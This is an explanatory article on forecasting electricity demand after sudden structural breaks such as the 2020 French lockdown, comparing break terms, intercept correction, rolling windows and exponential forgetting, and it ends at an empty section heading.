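# Forecasting after a sudden structural break: break terms, dynamic coefficients and fine-tuning on new data

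## What a structural break does to a forecasting model

A structural break is a sudden, lasting change in the relation between a forecasting model's inputs and the quantity it forecasts. A model fitted to data from before the break can go wrong within a day, and its errors do not average out because most of them have the same sign. French electricity demand went through a break in March 2020, when the government closed schools, restaurants and non-essential shops and then ordered people to stay at home. In the first two weeks, consumption was 15 to 20% lower than in an ordinary March, according to figures that Degremont and Beeker (2020) took from RTE, the French transmission grid operator. The economic crisis of 2008 and 2009 had reduced consumption by about 5%, according to *System Operations impact of Covid-19* (Carlini, Boulet and colleagues, 2020).

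Electricity is expensive to store, so producers plan their output from demand forecasts. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) cites an estimate that a 1% cut in forecasting error saves up to several hundred thousand dollars per gigawatt of peak demand. The French daily peak averaged 58 GW in 2022.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured how the lockdown affected the kind of model that EDF, the main French electricity provider, uses to forecast load. They fitted the model to data from January 2012 to August 2019 and then ran it forward without updating it.

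| Test period | MAPE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 1.39% | 1,085 MW |
| 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 4.83% | 2,961 MW |
| 16 April to 7 June 2020 | 3.12% | 1,753 MW |

The MAPE averaged about 3.8% over the twelve weeks after 16 March, according to the slides of Goude, Obst and colleagues (2021), *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdowns in France*. The model used observed temperatures, so this figure excludes the extra error that weather forecasts would add. Human experts had to correct the forecasts in the first weeks.

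MAPE and RMSE are two of the three usual ways to sum up forecast errors. Let $y_t$ be the demand at time $t$, $e_t$ the forecast error (demand minus forecast) and $n$ the number of forecasts. The mean absolute percentage error, the root mean squared error and the mean absolute error are then

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_t\frac{|e_t|}{y_t},\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t e_t^2},\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_t|e_t|.$$

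The MAE is the average size of the misses in megawatts. The RMSE squares each miss first, so large misses weigh more. For example, misses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 GW have an MAE of 2 GW and an RMSE of about 2.6 GW. The MAPE expresses each miss as a share of demand, which makes winter and spring comparable, but the same miss counts for more when demand is low. This is probably part of the reason the French model's MAPE rose three and a half times in the first month of lockdown while its RMSE rose only 2.7 times.

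### The French additive model

A regression computes a forecast by multiplying each input by a number and adding up the results. The numbers are the coefficients, and fitting the model means choosing the ones that would have kept the squared errors small on past data. A straight line is a poor description of how demand responds to temperature, since a cold day and a mild day do not differ from each other as a mild day and a warm one do. An additive model (GAM, for generalised additive model) therefore replaces the straight lines with smooth curves, one for each input or pair of inputs, and sums them. Obst and colleagues fitted a separate one for each of the 48 half-hours of the day:

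$$
\begin{aligned}
y_t ={}& \alpha_{i,j}+\beta_i D_t+\gamma W_t\\
&+f_1(t)+f_2(s_t)\\
&+f_3(t,c_t)+f_4(c'_t)+f_5(c''_t)+f_6(c^{\min}_t,c^{\max}_t)+\varepsilon_t .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $i$ is one of seven types of day and $j$ is winter or summer time, so $\alpha_{i,j}$ is a base level for each combination. $D_t$ and $W_t$ are lagged loads, meaning the demand at the same half-hour one day and one week earlier. The coefficient $\beta_i$ on the previous day's load depends on the type of day, so the Saturday coefficient multiplies Friday's load and the Monday coefficient multiplies Sunday's.

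The rest are curves. $f_1$ follows the long-run trend, and $f_2$ captures the effect of the time of year $s_t$, which runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. $f_3$ gives the effect of the temperature $c_t$, which can shift slowly over the years. The inputs of $f_4$, $f_5$ and $f_6$ are smoothed past temperatures (for $f_6$, the daily minimum and maximum). These are useful because buildings warm up and cool down slowly. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the inputs don't explain.

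Each curve is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, $f(x)=\sum_k b_k B_k(x)$, and the weights $b_k$ are also coefficients. The whole model is therefore a linear regression with a penalty that keeps the curves smooth, and only its coefficients can go out of date.

### Why the forecasts failed

None of these inputs indicates that the offices are shut. On Tuesday 24 March 2020, the formula still used the day type and temperature to add up the effects that had held on several hundred earlier Tuesdays, but demand now followed a different curve through the day. Obst and colleagues found that weekday profiles in both France and Italy had converged towards those of Saturdays, and Carlini and colleagues noted that the French afternoon dip had become as deep as the one at night. Narajewski and Ziel (2020) showed in *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns* that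 the gap between Saturday and Sunday also shrank heavily in Italy. But the resemblance to Saturdays was limited. When Obst and colleagues ran the old model as if every day were a Saturday, its forecasts were too low and its MAPE for the first month was 6.09%, worse than that of the unmodified model.

The two lagged loads did react to the lockdown, which explains why the error was around 5% when demand had fallen by 15 to 20%. Suppose demand is lower by $\delta$ every day from the break onwards and nothing else changes. On the first day, the forecast is too high by $\delta$. From the second day, the previous day's load is also lower by $\delta$, so the forecast falls by $\beta_i\delta$ and the error is $(1-\beta_i)\delta$. From the eighth day, the load a week earlier is lower too, and the error stays at $(1-\beta_i-\gamma)\delta$ until the coefficients change. With made-up values of 0.5 for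 $\beta_i$ and 0.3 for $\gamma$, a drop of 8 GW produces an error of 8 GW on the first day, 4 GW from the second and 1.6 GW from the eighth.

The real error did not shrink that neatly. On 16 and 17 March the unadapted model had an RMSE of 3,005 MW, only slightly higher than its RMSE for the whole month. Demand kept falling during the first weeks, so the day-old and week-old inputs always lagged behind it.

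The weekly pattern had also changed, and here the lagged loads made the forecasts worse. In another made-up example, which ignores the other inputs, demand in ordinary weeks is 60 GW on Friday and 52 GW on Saturday, and the fitted rule for Saturdays is 0.8 times Friday's load plus 4. Under lockdown, Friday's demand is 50 GW, already close to the usual Saturday level. The rule still applies the usual Friday-to-Saturday fall and forecasts 44 GW, when the true figure is perhaps 49. Monday forecasts are too high instead. If the rule is 0.75 times Sunday's load plus 24, an ordinary Sunday of 48 GW gives a correct Monday forecast of 60 GW. A lockdown Sunday of 44 GW gives 57 GW, but Monday's demand is only 50. This fits what Obst and colleagues found when they let the coefficients adjust to the lockdown data. The coefficients on the previous day's load fell for working days, most of all for Monday,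 and rose for the weekend, above all for Saturday.

Obst and colleagues also tried to make fuller use of recent errors by adding an ARIMA model, a standard time-series method that here forecasts the next error from the latest ones. The MAPE was still 4.28% in the first month and 2.65% in the weeks that followed. The problem extended beyond France. *Power and the Pandemic* (2020) found that week-ahead forecasts for 27 European countries and California were often too high in the same period and took about three to five weeks to correct.

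### What counts as a structural break

Write $x_t$ for the whole list of inputs at time $t$, lagged loads and basis functions included, and $\theta$ for the list of coefficients. A structural break at date $T$ means that

$$
\mathbb E[y_t\mid x_t]=\begin{cases}x_t^\top\theta_{\text{old}} & t<T,\\[2pt] x_t^\top\theta_{\text{new}} & t\ge T,\end{cases}\qquad \theta_{\text{old}}\neq\theta_{\text{new}}.
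$$

The left-hand side is the expected demand given the inputs, so demand that is lower than it used to be for the same inputs is evidence of a break. A fall in demand is not enough evidence by itself, since demand falls every spring.

A regime is a period during which the relation stays roughly the same, and a series can pass through many. The standard formulation, which Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, set out, has $m$ breaks and $m+1$ regimes:

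$$y_t = x_t^\top\beta + z_t^\top\delta_j + u_t \quad\text{in regime } j.$$

In their notation, $u_t$ is the noise, the coefficients $\beta$ stay the same throughout, and only the $\delta_j$ change from regime to regime. They call this a partial structural change, as opposed to a pure one, in which every coefficient changes. A partial change is easier for a forecaster to handle, because a few weeks of data can give much better estimates of a few new coefficients than of a hundred.

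Refitting the model to all the data, old and new, does not deal with a break. *Autoregressive approaches to import-export time series I* (2015) explains that an ordinary regression across two regimes estimates a relation that holds only on average, and the resulting forecasts are poor. In the French case, the refitted model would mostly have reflected the period before lockdown, because each half-hourly model had about 2,800 days of training data and the first month of lockdown would have added only 31.

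Three other things can produce a large error. With drift, the relation changes gradually, so $\theta$ moves a little at every step and there is no date $T$. An outlier is an unusual observation after which the old relation still holds. In the third case, only the inputs are unusual and $\theta$ hasn't changed. In synthetic data, the cause can be known. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that can add change points and anomalies, as separate options, to the same artificial series. A forecaster at a utility sees only the large error, not its cause.

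### Hard cases

A record cold spell can change demand sharply without causing a structural break. French demand reached its historic peak of 102.1 GW at 7 p.m. on 8 February 2012. RTE's *Bilan électrique 2012* (2013) estimates the winter sensitivity of demand at around 2,300 MW per degree Celsius and attributes some 40% of consumption during the cold wave directly to the temperature. A ten-degree drop would thus raise demand by 23 GW, more than the lockdown reduced it. But people heated their homes as they always do when it is cold, and the French model's temperature curves describe that behaviour, especially as its training period includes this cold spell. In a spell colder than anything in the training data, the curve is an extrapolation and the errors may be large, but they come from a poor estimate of the old relation. A forecaster who mistook them for a break and discounted past data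 would lose the best evidence about cold days.

A one-day strike is an outlier, and the most similar events that researchers have studied closely are public holidays. *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days* (2018) reports that French demand is considerably lower on such days than on normal days, and that it is also lower on the days next to them. A strike causes forecast errors even after it ends, because the model uses lagged loads. If demand drops by $\delta$ for one day, the forecast is too high that day, too low by $\beta_i\delta$ the next day, when everyone is back at work, and too low by $\gamma\delta$ a week later. These later errors occur even though the relation has not changed. This may be why, in *Short-term Forecasting of Anomalous Load Using Rule-based Triple Seasonal Methods* (2014), explicit rules for anomalous days about halved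 the MAPE on those days and also improved forecasts for the normal days around them. The second day's error can help distinguish a strike from a break, since its sign is opposite to the first day's after a strike and the same after a break, provided that $\beta_i$ is below 1 and the noise is not large enough to hide the pattern.

If a few more office workers move to home working each month, the change is drift by definition. Whether a faster change counts as drift or a break depends on how fast the relation moves compared with how often the model gets new data. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, removed the effects of temperature and season from French demand between 2018 and early 2023 and searched what was left for shifts in its mean. The two largest fell on 10 October 2022, at the start of a winter of energy saving with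 demand 10.6% below expectation, and on 15 March 2020. A five-week transition led up to the October shift, which looks like a break on a five-year chart but like 35 small changes to someone who updates a model every morning.

A structural break is always relative to a model's inputs, so changing the inputs can remove part of it. In the same study, Doumèche and colleagues used mobile phone data to build an index of how many people are at work, and demand rises with it. They could not yet separate the part due to home working from the parts due to economic growth and employment. But if a model includes such an index, a fall in office attendance becomes an unusual input instead of a change in $\theta$, at least to the extent that the index captures it.

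The last case is a lockdown that the government announces days ahead, which is still a break because the definition doesn't depend on whether anyone saw it coming. The announcement gives only an approximate date for the break. The French government announced closures on 14 March 2020 and the stay-at-home order took effect at midday on the 17th. The search by Doumèche and colleagues dated the break to the 15th, while Obst and colleagues counted from the 16th because behaviour had already changed by then. The announcement also doesn't show how large the break will be. During the first week of the second lockdown, in autumn 2020, consumption fell by only about one further point, to 3 or 4% below its expected level, according to RTE's *Le mensuel de l'électricité* (2021). *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023) treats the second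 and third lockdowns as normal periods in its French test data. Applying the March effect in November would have made the forecasts worse.

### Reacting fast and staying steady

Telling a break from an outlier matters because the right response to one is wrong for the other. The simplest repair after a break, which econometricians call intercept correction, adds a fraction $w$ of the latest forecast error to the next forecast. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026), an old model keeps forecasting towards the old level after a shift, and a correction from recent errors removes much of that bias but adds variance when no shift has happened. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) reports the same bias in econometric models that pull forecasts back to a long-run equilibrium, and notes that differencing reduces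 it but also adds variance.

A short calculation shows how steep the price can be. Let the error of the old model be $\delta+\varepsilon_t$, where $\delta$ is the lasting shift (zero if nothing has happened) and $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After the correction the error is $(1-w)\delta+\varepsilon_t-w\varepsilon_{t-1}$, and its mean square is

$$(1-w)^2\delta^2+(1+w^2)\sigma^2 .$$

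With $w=1$, the shift drops out and the mean squared error is $2\sigma^2$, compared with $\delta^2+\sigma^2$ for the uncorrected model. The full correction therefore lowers the mean squared error when the shift is larger than the usual scatter, but doubles it when there is no shift. The best fraction is $w=\delta^2/(\delta^2+\sigma^2)$, and calculating it requires knowing $\delta$.

As a rough guide, if $\sigma$ is 1,085 MW, the French model's RMSE in the months before the lockdown, full correction would hold the RMSE at about 1,530 MW in any period. That is far below the 2,961 MW of the first month of lockdown, but about 40% above what the model achieves in an ordinary winter with no correction. In practice, the lockdown shift varied with the day of the week and kept growing, and the best single adapted model that Obst and colleagues tried got no lower than about 1,900 MW in that month.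 In normal times, errors on neighbouring days resemble each other, so a correction adds less error than it would under independent noise. It can still add a lot. In tests by Kim and colleagues on the official day-ahead demand forecasts for seven European zones, a corrector that followed recent errors raised the mean squared error by 85% where the published forecast was already accurate.

Obst and colleagues say that every adaptive method, whether it faces a break or smooth drift, must balance reacting well to change against behaving well in stable periods. On the evening of 16 March 2020, a forecaster at EDF had one working day of large errors to judge from. With $w$ near 1, the next forecast would have been right if a lockdown had caused those errors, but badly wrong if the cause had been a strike.

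## Break terms and the weight given to old data

A forecaster who thinks a break has happened can keep the fitted model and add an input that marks the new regime. Let $S_t$ be 0 before the break date $T$ and 1 from then on. The regression becomes

$$y_t=x_t^\top\theta+\delta S_t+\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\delta$ is the shift in demand for the same inputs. Years of old data pin down $\theta$ almost completely, so the new observations have to supply only one number. Least squares sets $\hat\delta$ to (practically) the average error of the old model since the break. With $n_2$ post-break observations and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the next forecast has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2(1+1/n_2)$. If $\sigma$ is 1,085 MW, as in the rough guide above, that means an RMSE of about 1,530 MW after one observation, 1,190 MW after five and 1,110 MW after twenty. These figures assume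 that the shift has a constant size, which it did not have in March 2020.

Other repairs also keep the coefficients constant within each regime but add something different to the regression.

| Repair | Added to $x_t^\top\theta$ | Post-break observations needed for a fit |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | $\delta S_t$ | 1 |
| Level shift for each type of day | $\sum_i\delta_i S_t\mathbf 1[\text{day type }i]$ | 1 of each type, so at least a week |
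| Slope change for input $k$ | $\delta S_t+\delta_k S_t x_{k,t}$ | 2, at different values of $x_{k,t}$ |
| New value for every coefficient | $S_t x_t^\top\delta$ | as many as there are coefficients |
| Dummy for each day | $\sum_s\delta_s\mathbf 1[t=s]$ | 1 for each dummy |
| One-off holiday | a dummy for each day of the lockdown | 1 for each dummy |
| Intercept correction | $w$ times the average of the last $m$ errors | $m$, which can be 1 |

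A fit to the minimum number of observations is poor. With $p$ new coefficients estimated from $n_2$ days of data after the break, the mean squared error on days that resemble those already observed is about $\sigma^2(1+p/n_2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. After two weeks, estimating a single level shift raises the error 7% above the noise variance, and estimating seven separate shifts raises it 50%. A regression that re-estimates 100 coefficients needs 200 days to reach the same 50%.

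A new slope may also be poorly estimated because the new data cover only a narrow range of the input. If temperatures in the first 20 days of a regime have a standard deviation of 3°C, the standard error of a new temperature slope is $\sigma/(3\sqrt{20})$, or about 80 MW per degree in the French case. This has little effect on forecasts in April, but on a day 15 degrees colder it produces an error of 1,200 MW.

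### Level shifts, dummies and holidays

Lagged loads complicate even the simple level shift. In the earlier example of a lasting 8 GW drop, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, the error averages about 4.6 GW over the first week. If the forecaster subtracts that average on the eighth day from a forecast that is by then only 1.6 GW too high, the result is 3 GW too low. The remedy is to apply the shift to the lagged loads as well, by replacing $S_t$ with

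$$S_t-\beta_i S_{t-1}-\gamma S_{t-7},$$

where $t$ counts days. This input equals 1 on the first day, 0.5 on the next six and 0.2 afterwards, and it still has only one coefficient to estimate. It is correct as long as $\beta_i$ and $\gamma$ keep their old values, and the lockdown changed both the level and the coefficients on the previous day's load.

A dummy for a single day is an input equal to 1 on that day and 0 on all others. Its coefficient absorbs that day's entire error, so the rest of the fit is the same as if the day were missing from the data. This keeps the day from changing the old coefficients when the model is refitted, but it doesn't change the forecast for tomorrow. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, used a one-time dummy for March 2020 in some of her regressions on sixty years of monthly US data, which amounts to treating that month as a pure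 COVID shock.

After a single post-break observation, the dummy and the level shift are the same column of numbers, zeros followed by a 1. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) therefore leaves the last date out of its set of possible level shifts. Both terms fit the past equally well, but the level shift carries the whole error into the next forecast, while the dummy drops it. The forecaster has to choose between them using information from outside the data, such as the news.

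The documentation for Prophet, Facebook's open-source forecasting package, suggests entering the 2020 lockdowns as one-off holidays. Prophet gives each day in a holiday's window its own coefficient, with a penalty on its size, so this amounts to adding a set of daily dummies. These keep the lockdown from distorting the trend and seasonal curves, which helps when forecasting 2022 from data that include 2020. They do not help with forecasting during the lockdown, because there are no data yet to estimate the next day's coefficient and the forecast falls back on the old relation.

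Intercept correction skips the regression. The version that averages the last $m$ errors is

$$\hat y^{\text{corr}}_{t+1}=\hat y_{t+1}+\frac{w}{m}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}e_{t-j}.$$

With $w=1$ and $m=n_2$, this is the level shift with the old coefficients frozen. If $m$ is fixed, it needs no break date and fades on its own once the old relation returns.

The correction works only if forecast errors persist. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) includes simulations in which the persistence of two processes, meaning how closely each value follows the previous one, changes halfway through the sample. When persistence fell sharply in both processes, two versions of the correction lowered the mean squared error of a combined forecast by about a quarter over the whole sample, but raised it by 11% and 21% after the break. When persistence rose, or fell in only one process, the corrections still helped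 after the break. In every scenario, they did worse in the first twelve periods after the break than later. A correction can therefore be expected to help least soon after a break, when it is most needed, although these simulated breaks changed how long errors last and not the level of the series.

### Inputs that measure the event

A 0/1 variable treats every lockdown day alike. An input $G_t$ that measures the event itself, such as the number of infections or the strictness of the rules, can rise and fall with it:

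$$y_t=x_t^\top\theta+\eta G_t+\varepsilon_t .$$

$\eta$ is hard to estimate. If $G_t$ was 0 on every day before the break, every value of $\eta$ fits the old data equally well, and the input can't help the forecast until post-break data arrive. Ng's indicators (monthly US hospitalisations, positive tests and deaths) were practically zero until March 2020, which left fewer than twelve observations for estimating their effect. The results then depend heavily on how the regression uses the indicators. A regression with a dummy for March put the expected level of a purchasing managers' index in April 2020 at 53.9, close to its February value of 53.0, while one that relied on the COVID indicator alone put it at 42.1.

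The effect must also stay the same after a model has learned it. The United States recorded about 876,000 positive tests in April 2020 and 6.3 million in December, after real activity had rebounded. A regression fitted in April, when positive tests coincided with an economic collapse, would have forecast a collapse seven times as large in December. Ng used the monthly growth of the indicators instead of their level, and growth was large only at the outbreak.

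Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, tested an event input by forecasting France's average electricity load for each day from January 2019 to mid-January 2021. They used TabICL, a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network pretrained on many tables. It takes past rows with known outcomes as context and predicts the outcome for a new row without further training. The event input was the Oxford Government Response Index, a score of how many measures a government has taken against COVID and how strict they are. The table gives the RMSE in megawatts.

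| TabICL run | Before lockdown | Lockdown, 17 March to 11 May 2020 | After lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed context | 683.5 | 4,453.8 | 1,137.9 |
| Rerun daily with all past data | 670.3 | 2,943.6 | 687.4 |
| Rerun daily, with the index | 668.0 | 1,132.6 | 699.5 |

The model could learn the effect of the index because it was rerun daily, with every earlier day in its context, including the lockdown days up to the day before. On 17 March the context contained about 3,000 days, very few of them with a high index. By mid-April it also contained a month of lockdown days, which the index distinguished from all the others. The run without the index had the same days in its context, but it had only its ordinary inputs, such as the lagged loads, to distinguish lockdown days from normal ones, so it relied on 3,000 old days that no longer applied.

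The gain from the policy index is far too large to be due to chance in a 56-day sample. The 95% bootstrap interval for the lockdown RMSE runs from 579 to 1,425 MW with the index and from 1,914 to 3,742 MW without it. TabPFN, another tabular foundation model, shows almost the same gap (1,165.5 against 2,943.3 MW). Wang and colleagues do not report a run with the index and a fixed context, which would have given the model almost no data to learn the effect from. They also don't report a run with a plain 0/1 variable, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the index's values and how much from marking the new regime. After the lockdown, the index made the TabICL forecasts slightly worse, possibly because the autumn lockdown came with strict rules but a much smaller fall in demand.

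Inputs that already varied before the break avoid most of this trouble. Workplace attendance, for example, falls every August and Christmas, so a model can learn its effect in normal years. Doumèche and colleagues built an index of people at work from mobile phone data, which is an input of this kind. A lockdown may still push such inputs beyond their past range.

### The best mix of old and new data

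A break term discards the old data for one purpose, estimating the shifted coefficient, and keeps them for everything else. Discarding them isn't always right even for the shifted coefficient. The simplest case is a series that varies around a constant mean, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. There are $n_1$ observations from before the break, with average $\bar y_1$, and $n_2$ from after it, with average $\bar y_2$. The true mean has moved by $\delta$. Take a mix with weight $\omega$ on the old average:

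$$\hat\mu=\omega\bar y_1+(1-\omega)\bar y_2 .$$

The old average misses the new mean by $\delta$, so the mix has a bias of size $\omega\delta$. The two averages have variances $\sigma^2/n_1$ and $\sigma^2/n_2$ and are independent. The mean squared error of the mix, as an estimate of the new mean, is therefore

$$\omega^2\left(\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_1}\right)+(1-\omega)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n_2}.$$

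Setting the derivative with respect to $\omega$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$\omega^*=\frac{\sigma^2/n_2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2/n_1+\sigma^2/n_2}.$$

With one new observation and a very long history, $1-\omega^*$ is $\delta^2/(\delta^2+\sigma^2)$, which is again the best fraction for intercept correction.

Let $\sigma^2=1$, $n_1=1000$ and $n_2=5$. The old mean gets a weight of about 0.05 when the break has size 2 and about 0.69 when it has size 0.3. The mean squared errors are as follows.

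| Estimate of the new mean | Break of 0.3 | Break of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old mean alone | 0.091 | 4.001 |
| New mean alone | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| All 1,005 observations, equally weighted | 0.090 | 3.961 |
| Best mix | 0.063 | 0.190 |

After the small break, the mean of the thousand old observations forecasts better than the mean of the five new ones, even though the old data are slightly off. The new mean becomes the better of the two only from 11 new observations, when $1/n_2$ first drops below 0.091. After the large break the old data help very little, since the best mix of the two means is only 5% better than the new mean alone.

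For a single mean, dropping the old data adds at most $\sigma^2/n_2$ to the expected squared error, and this shrinks every day. Keeping them can add $\delta^2$, which has no upper limit and doesn't shrink, so a forecaster in doubt should lean towards the new data. In a regression, the case for dropping the old data is weaker, because the error this adds is multiplied by the number of coefficients. With 100 coefficients and 20 days, the new data alone do not determine a unique fit.

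If a constant shift caused the whole rise in the RMSE during the first month of the French break, from 1,085 to 2,961 MW, $\delta$ would be about 2.5 times $\sigma$, and after five days the old level should get a weight of 3%. The change in how demand responds to a cold day was probably much smaller relative to the error in estimating it from five days of data, so the old temperature curves should get nearly all the weight. The main argument for break terms is that no single weighting of whole days can give the old level so little weight and the old temperature curves so much. Break terms in effect weight the old data separately for each coefficient, with a weight of 0 for the coefficients that get a break term and practically 1 for the others.

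A penalty $\kappa\delta^2$ on the level shift in the regression gives weights in between. The estimated shift becomes $n_2/(n_2+\kappa)$ times the average error. With a long history, the best penalty is $\kappa=\sigma^2/\delta^2$, which reproduces $\omega^*$. The penalised break term can therefore be small when there are few days of new data and grow towards the full correction as days accumulate.

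### Windows and forgetting factors

Practitioners usually control the weight of old data more crudely, by choosing how far back the estimation sample goes. A post-break window uses only the $n_2$ new observations, while a rolling window always uses the last $s$. If $s$ is 30, 25 of the observations are still old five days after the break, and the estimated mean has moved on average only a sixth of the way to the new mean. The bias is gone after 30 days, but the variance of the estimate never falls below $\sigma^2/30$.

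It can pay to let the window reach back a little beyond the break. With $d$ observations in the current regime and a window of $s\ge d$, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s}+\delta^2\left(1-\frac ds\right)^2,$$

and the best share of old observations in the window is $\sigma^2/(2d\delta^2)$, or all the available data if this comes out too large. After five days and a break of 0.5 (with $\sigma=1$), the share is 40%. A window of eight observations has an error of 0.160, compared with 0.200 for the five new ones. For a break of 0.3 the formula calls for the entire history, and for a break of 2 it calls for none of it.

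Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, prove a version of this trade-off for linear regressions, step functions and neural networks, with noise that may be correlated over time. They split the excess error of a forecast into a learning error, due to having few data, and a drift error, due to having the wrong data. For a window of length $s$, their bound is

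$$\frac{c}{s^{b}}+C^2\Delta^2\left(1-\frac ds\right)^2 .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the size of the break, $C$ allows for a change in the distribution of the inputs, and $c$ grows with the complexity of the model. The exponent $b$ is 1 for a linear regression and smaller for more flexible models, which learn more slowly. After a small simplification, the share of old data that minimises the bound is $bc/(2C^2\Delta^2d^b)$. This share rises with the complexity of the model and falls with the age of the regime and the square of the break size. A window that stops at the break has an error of $c/d^b$ however long the history is. The bound holds only up to an unknown constant, so it can show whether to lengthen or shorten a window but not how many days the window should cover.

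Even the best window uses old data inefficiently. In the example with a break of 0.5, the eight-observation window puts a weight of 3/8 on old data, all of it on three noisy days. The best mix puts a similar weight, 0.44, on old data but spreads it over all thousand old observations, and its error is 0.111 instead of 0.160. It gives every old observation the same small weight and every new one the same larger weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) derived optimal weights for regressions with breaks, and these also take the form of a step, as Pesaran and Smith (2024) recount in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*. For a mean, each new observation gets $1+n_1\delta^2/\sigma^2$ times the weight of each old one, which is 91 times for the break of 0.3 and 4,001 times for the break of 2.

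Exponential forgetting replaces the step by a smooth decline. Exponentially weighted least squares (EWLS) chooses the coefficients

$$\hat\theta_t=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{s<t}\lambda^{\,t-1-s}\left(y_s-x_s^\top\theta\right)^2,$$

usually with a small penalty that keeps the solution stable. The forgetting factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and each observation loses a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its weight at every step. A recursive formula updates the solution after each observation, so nobody has to refit anything. After $k$ days in a new regime, the old data still have a share of about $\lambda^k$ of the total weight. With $\lambda=0.95$ this is 77% after five days, 49% after two weeks and 10% after 45 days.

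A smaller $\lambda$ makes estimates permanently noisier. Brock and Nagler measure the information left after weighting by the effective sample size, $1/\sum_s w_s^2$ for weights that sum to 1. For a long series with exponential weights, this is $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, or 39 for $\lambda=0.95$ and 9 for $\lambda=0.8$. A mean with $\lambda=0.8$ cuts the weight on old data by two thirds in five days but adds 11% to the mean squared error in quiet times. A regression with eight inputs and the same $\lambda$ would add nearly 90%.

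Wang and colleagues keep the number of inputs that small by applying EWLS to the forecasts of seven fitted models and a constant, rather than re-estimating a full demand model. The constant can absorb a sudden fall in demand while the weights on the seven forecasts barely change, so it acts as a level shift that needs no break date. The best forgetting factor, chosen afterwards, was 0.9990 before the lockdown, 0.977 during it (with an RMSE of about 1,000 MW) and 0.9997 after it. These factors correspond to nominal memories, $1/(1-\lambda)$, of about 1,000, 44 and 3,400 days. The actual memories differ somewhat because the implementation adds a little uncertainty to the coefficients at each step. No single factor suits all three periods, so Wang and colleagues run sixteen of them side by side.

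### Uncertain dates and sizes

All of these calculations assume that the date and size of the break are known, but a forecaster in the first week knows neither. For the French lockdown, the candidate dates ran from 15 to 17 March. Suppose there are five new daily observations, a break of size 2 and $\sigma=1$. If the break term starts two days too early, the estimate includes two old observations and the mean squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.47. If it starts two days too late, the estimate leaves out two new observations and the error rises to 0.33. It is therefore better to date a large break too late than too early.

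The size of the break is harder to estimate. The obvious estimate, $\bar y_2-\bar y_1$, has a standard error of 0.45 in the running example, so it will often be near 0 or 0.75 when the true break is 0.3. The expected square of this difference is the denominator of $\omega^*$, which suggests estimating the weight as $(\sigma^2/n_2)/(\bar y_2-\bar y_1)^2$, with a maximum of 1. If the observed difference is 0.75, the old mean gets a weight of 0.36, and if it is 0.15, the old mean gets all the weight. The estimated weight is reliable for large breaks, when the old data clearly should get little weight, but erratic for small ones, when the old data are most useful. Pesaran and Smith also say that the difficulty of estimating the size of a recent break is the obstacle to using optimal weights.

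Some methods choose the window from the data without estimating a break. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) keeps the longest window that is not significantly worse than any shorter one. To compare a long window with, say, the last 50 observations, the method estimates the model on each and measures both models' losses on those 50. The long window fails if its loss is higher by more than a threshold. The method sets this threshold by resampling the 50 observations many times and recording how much the loss varies by chance. In simulations and on financial data from the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, it generally had lower losses than fixed windows and reacted sooner, though not in every scenario.

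For a mean with five new observations, a 90% threshold is a difference of roughly $0.7\sigma$. A break of $2\sigma$ would almost always shorten the window, while a break of $0.3\sigma$ would usually go undetected. Both outcomes are right, since the long window is still better five days after a break of $0.3\sigma$. The test does worse with breaks between these sizes. A break of $0.7\sigma$ would go undetected about half the time, and missing it adds about $0.49\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error, more than twice the error from using the five new observations alone.

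Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, chooses the window that minimises the estimated squared error of the next forecast, in regressions that summarise many economic series by a few common factors. The theory assumes that the coefficients change smoothly. With such drift, the bias grows steadily with the length of the window, so an intermediate length is best. After a sudden break, the bias is zero until the window extends back past the break date, and then it jumps. A criterion designed for smooth change may therefore select a window that suits neither regime.

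When the date and size of a break are uncertain, the standard approach is to average over windows or weighting schemes instead of choosing one. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), whose work Li and colleagues review, proposed either selecting a window by cross-validation or combining the forecasts from several. Averaging helps with small breaks. In the running example, the plain average of the estimates from windows of 5, 30 and 365 observations requires neither the date nor the size of the break. After a break of 0.3, its mean squared error is 0.068, close to the 0.063 of the best mix and much lower than the 0.200 of the new data alone.

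After a break of 2, however, the same average has an error of 1.5, more than seven times that of the five-day window, because two of its three windows contain mostly old data. Equal weights work well for small breaks but poorly for large ones such as lockdowns. Basing the weights on recent errors solves this problem. After a large break, forecasts from the long windows are off by about 2 every day, so the weight shifts to the short window within a few days. After a small break, their extra error is hard to distinguish from noise, so the weights stay nearly equal.

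## Dynamic coefficients and the Kalman filter

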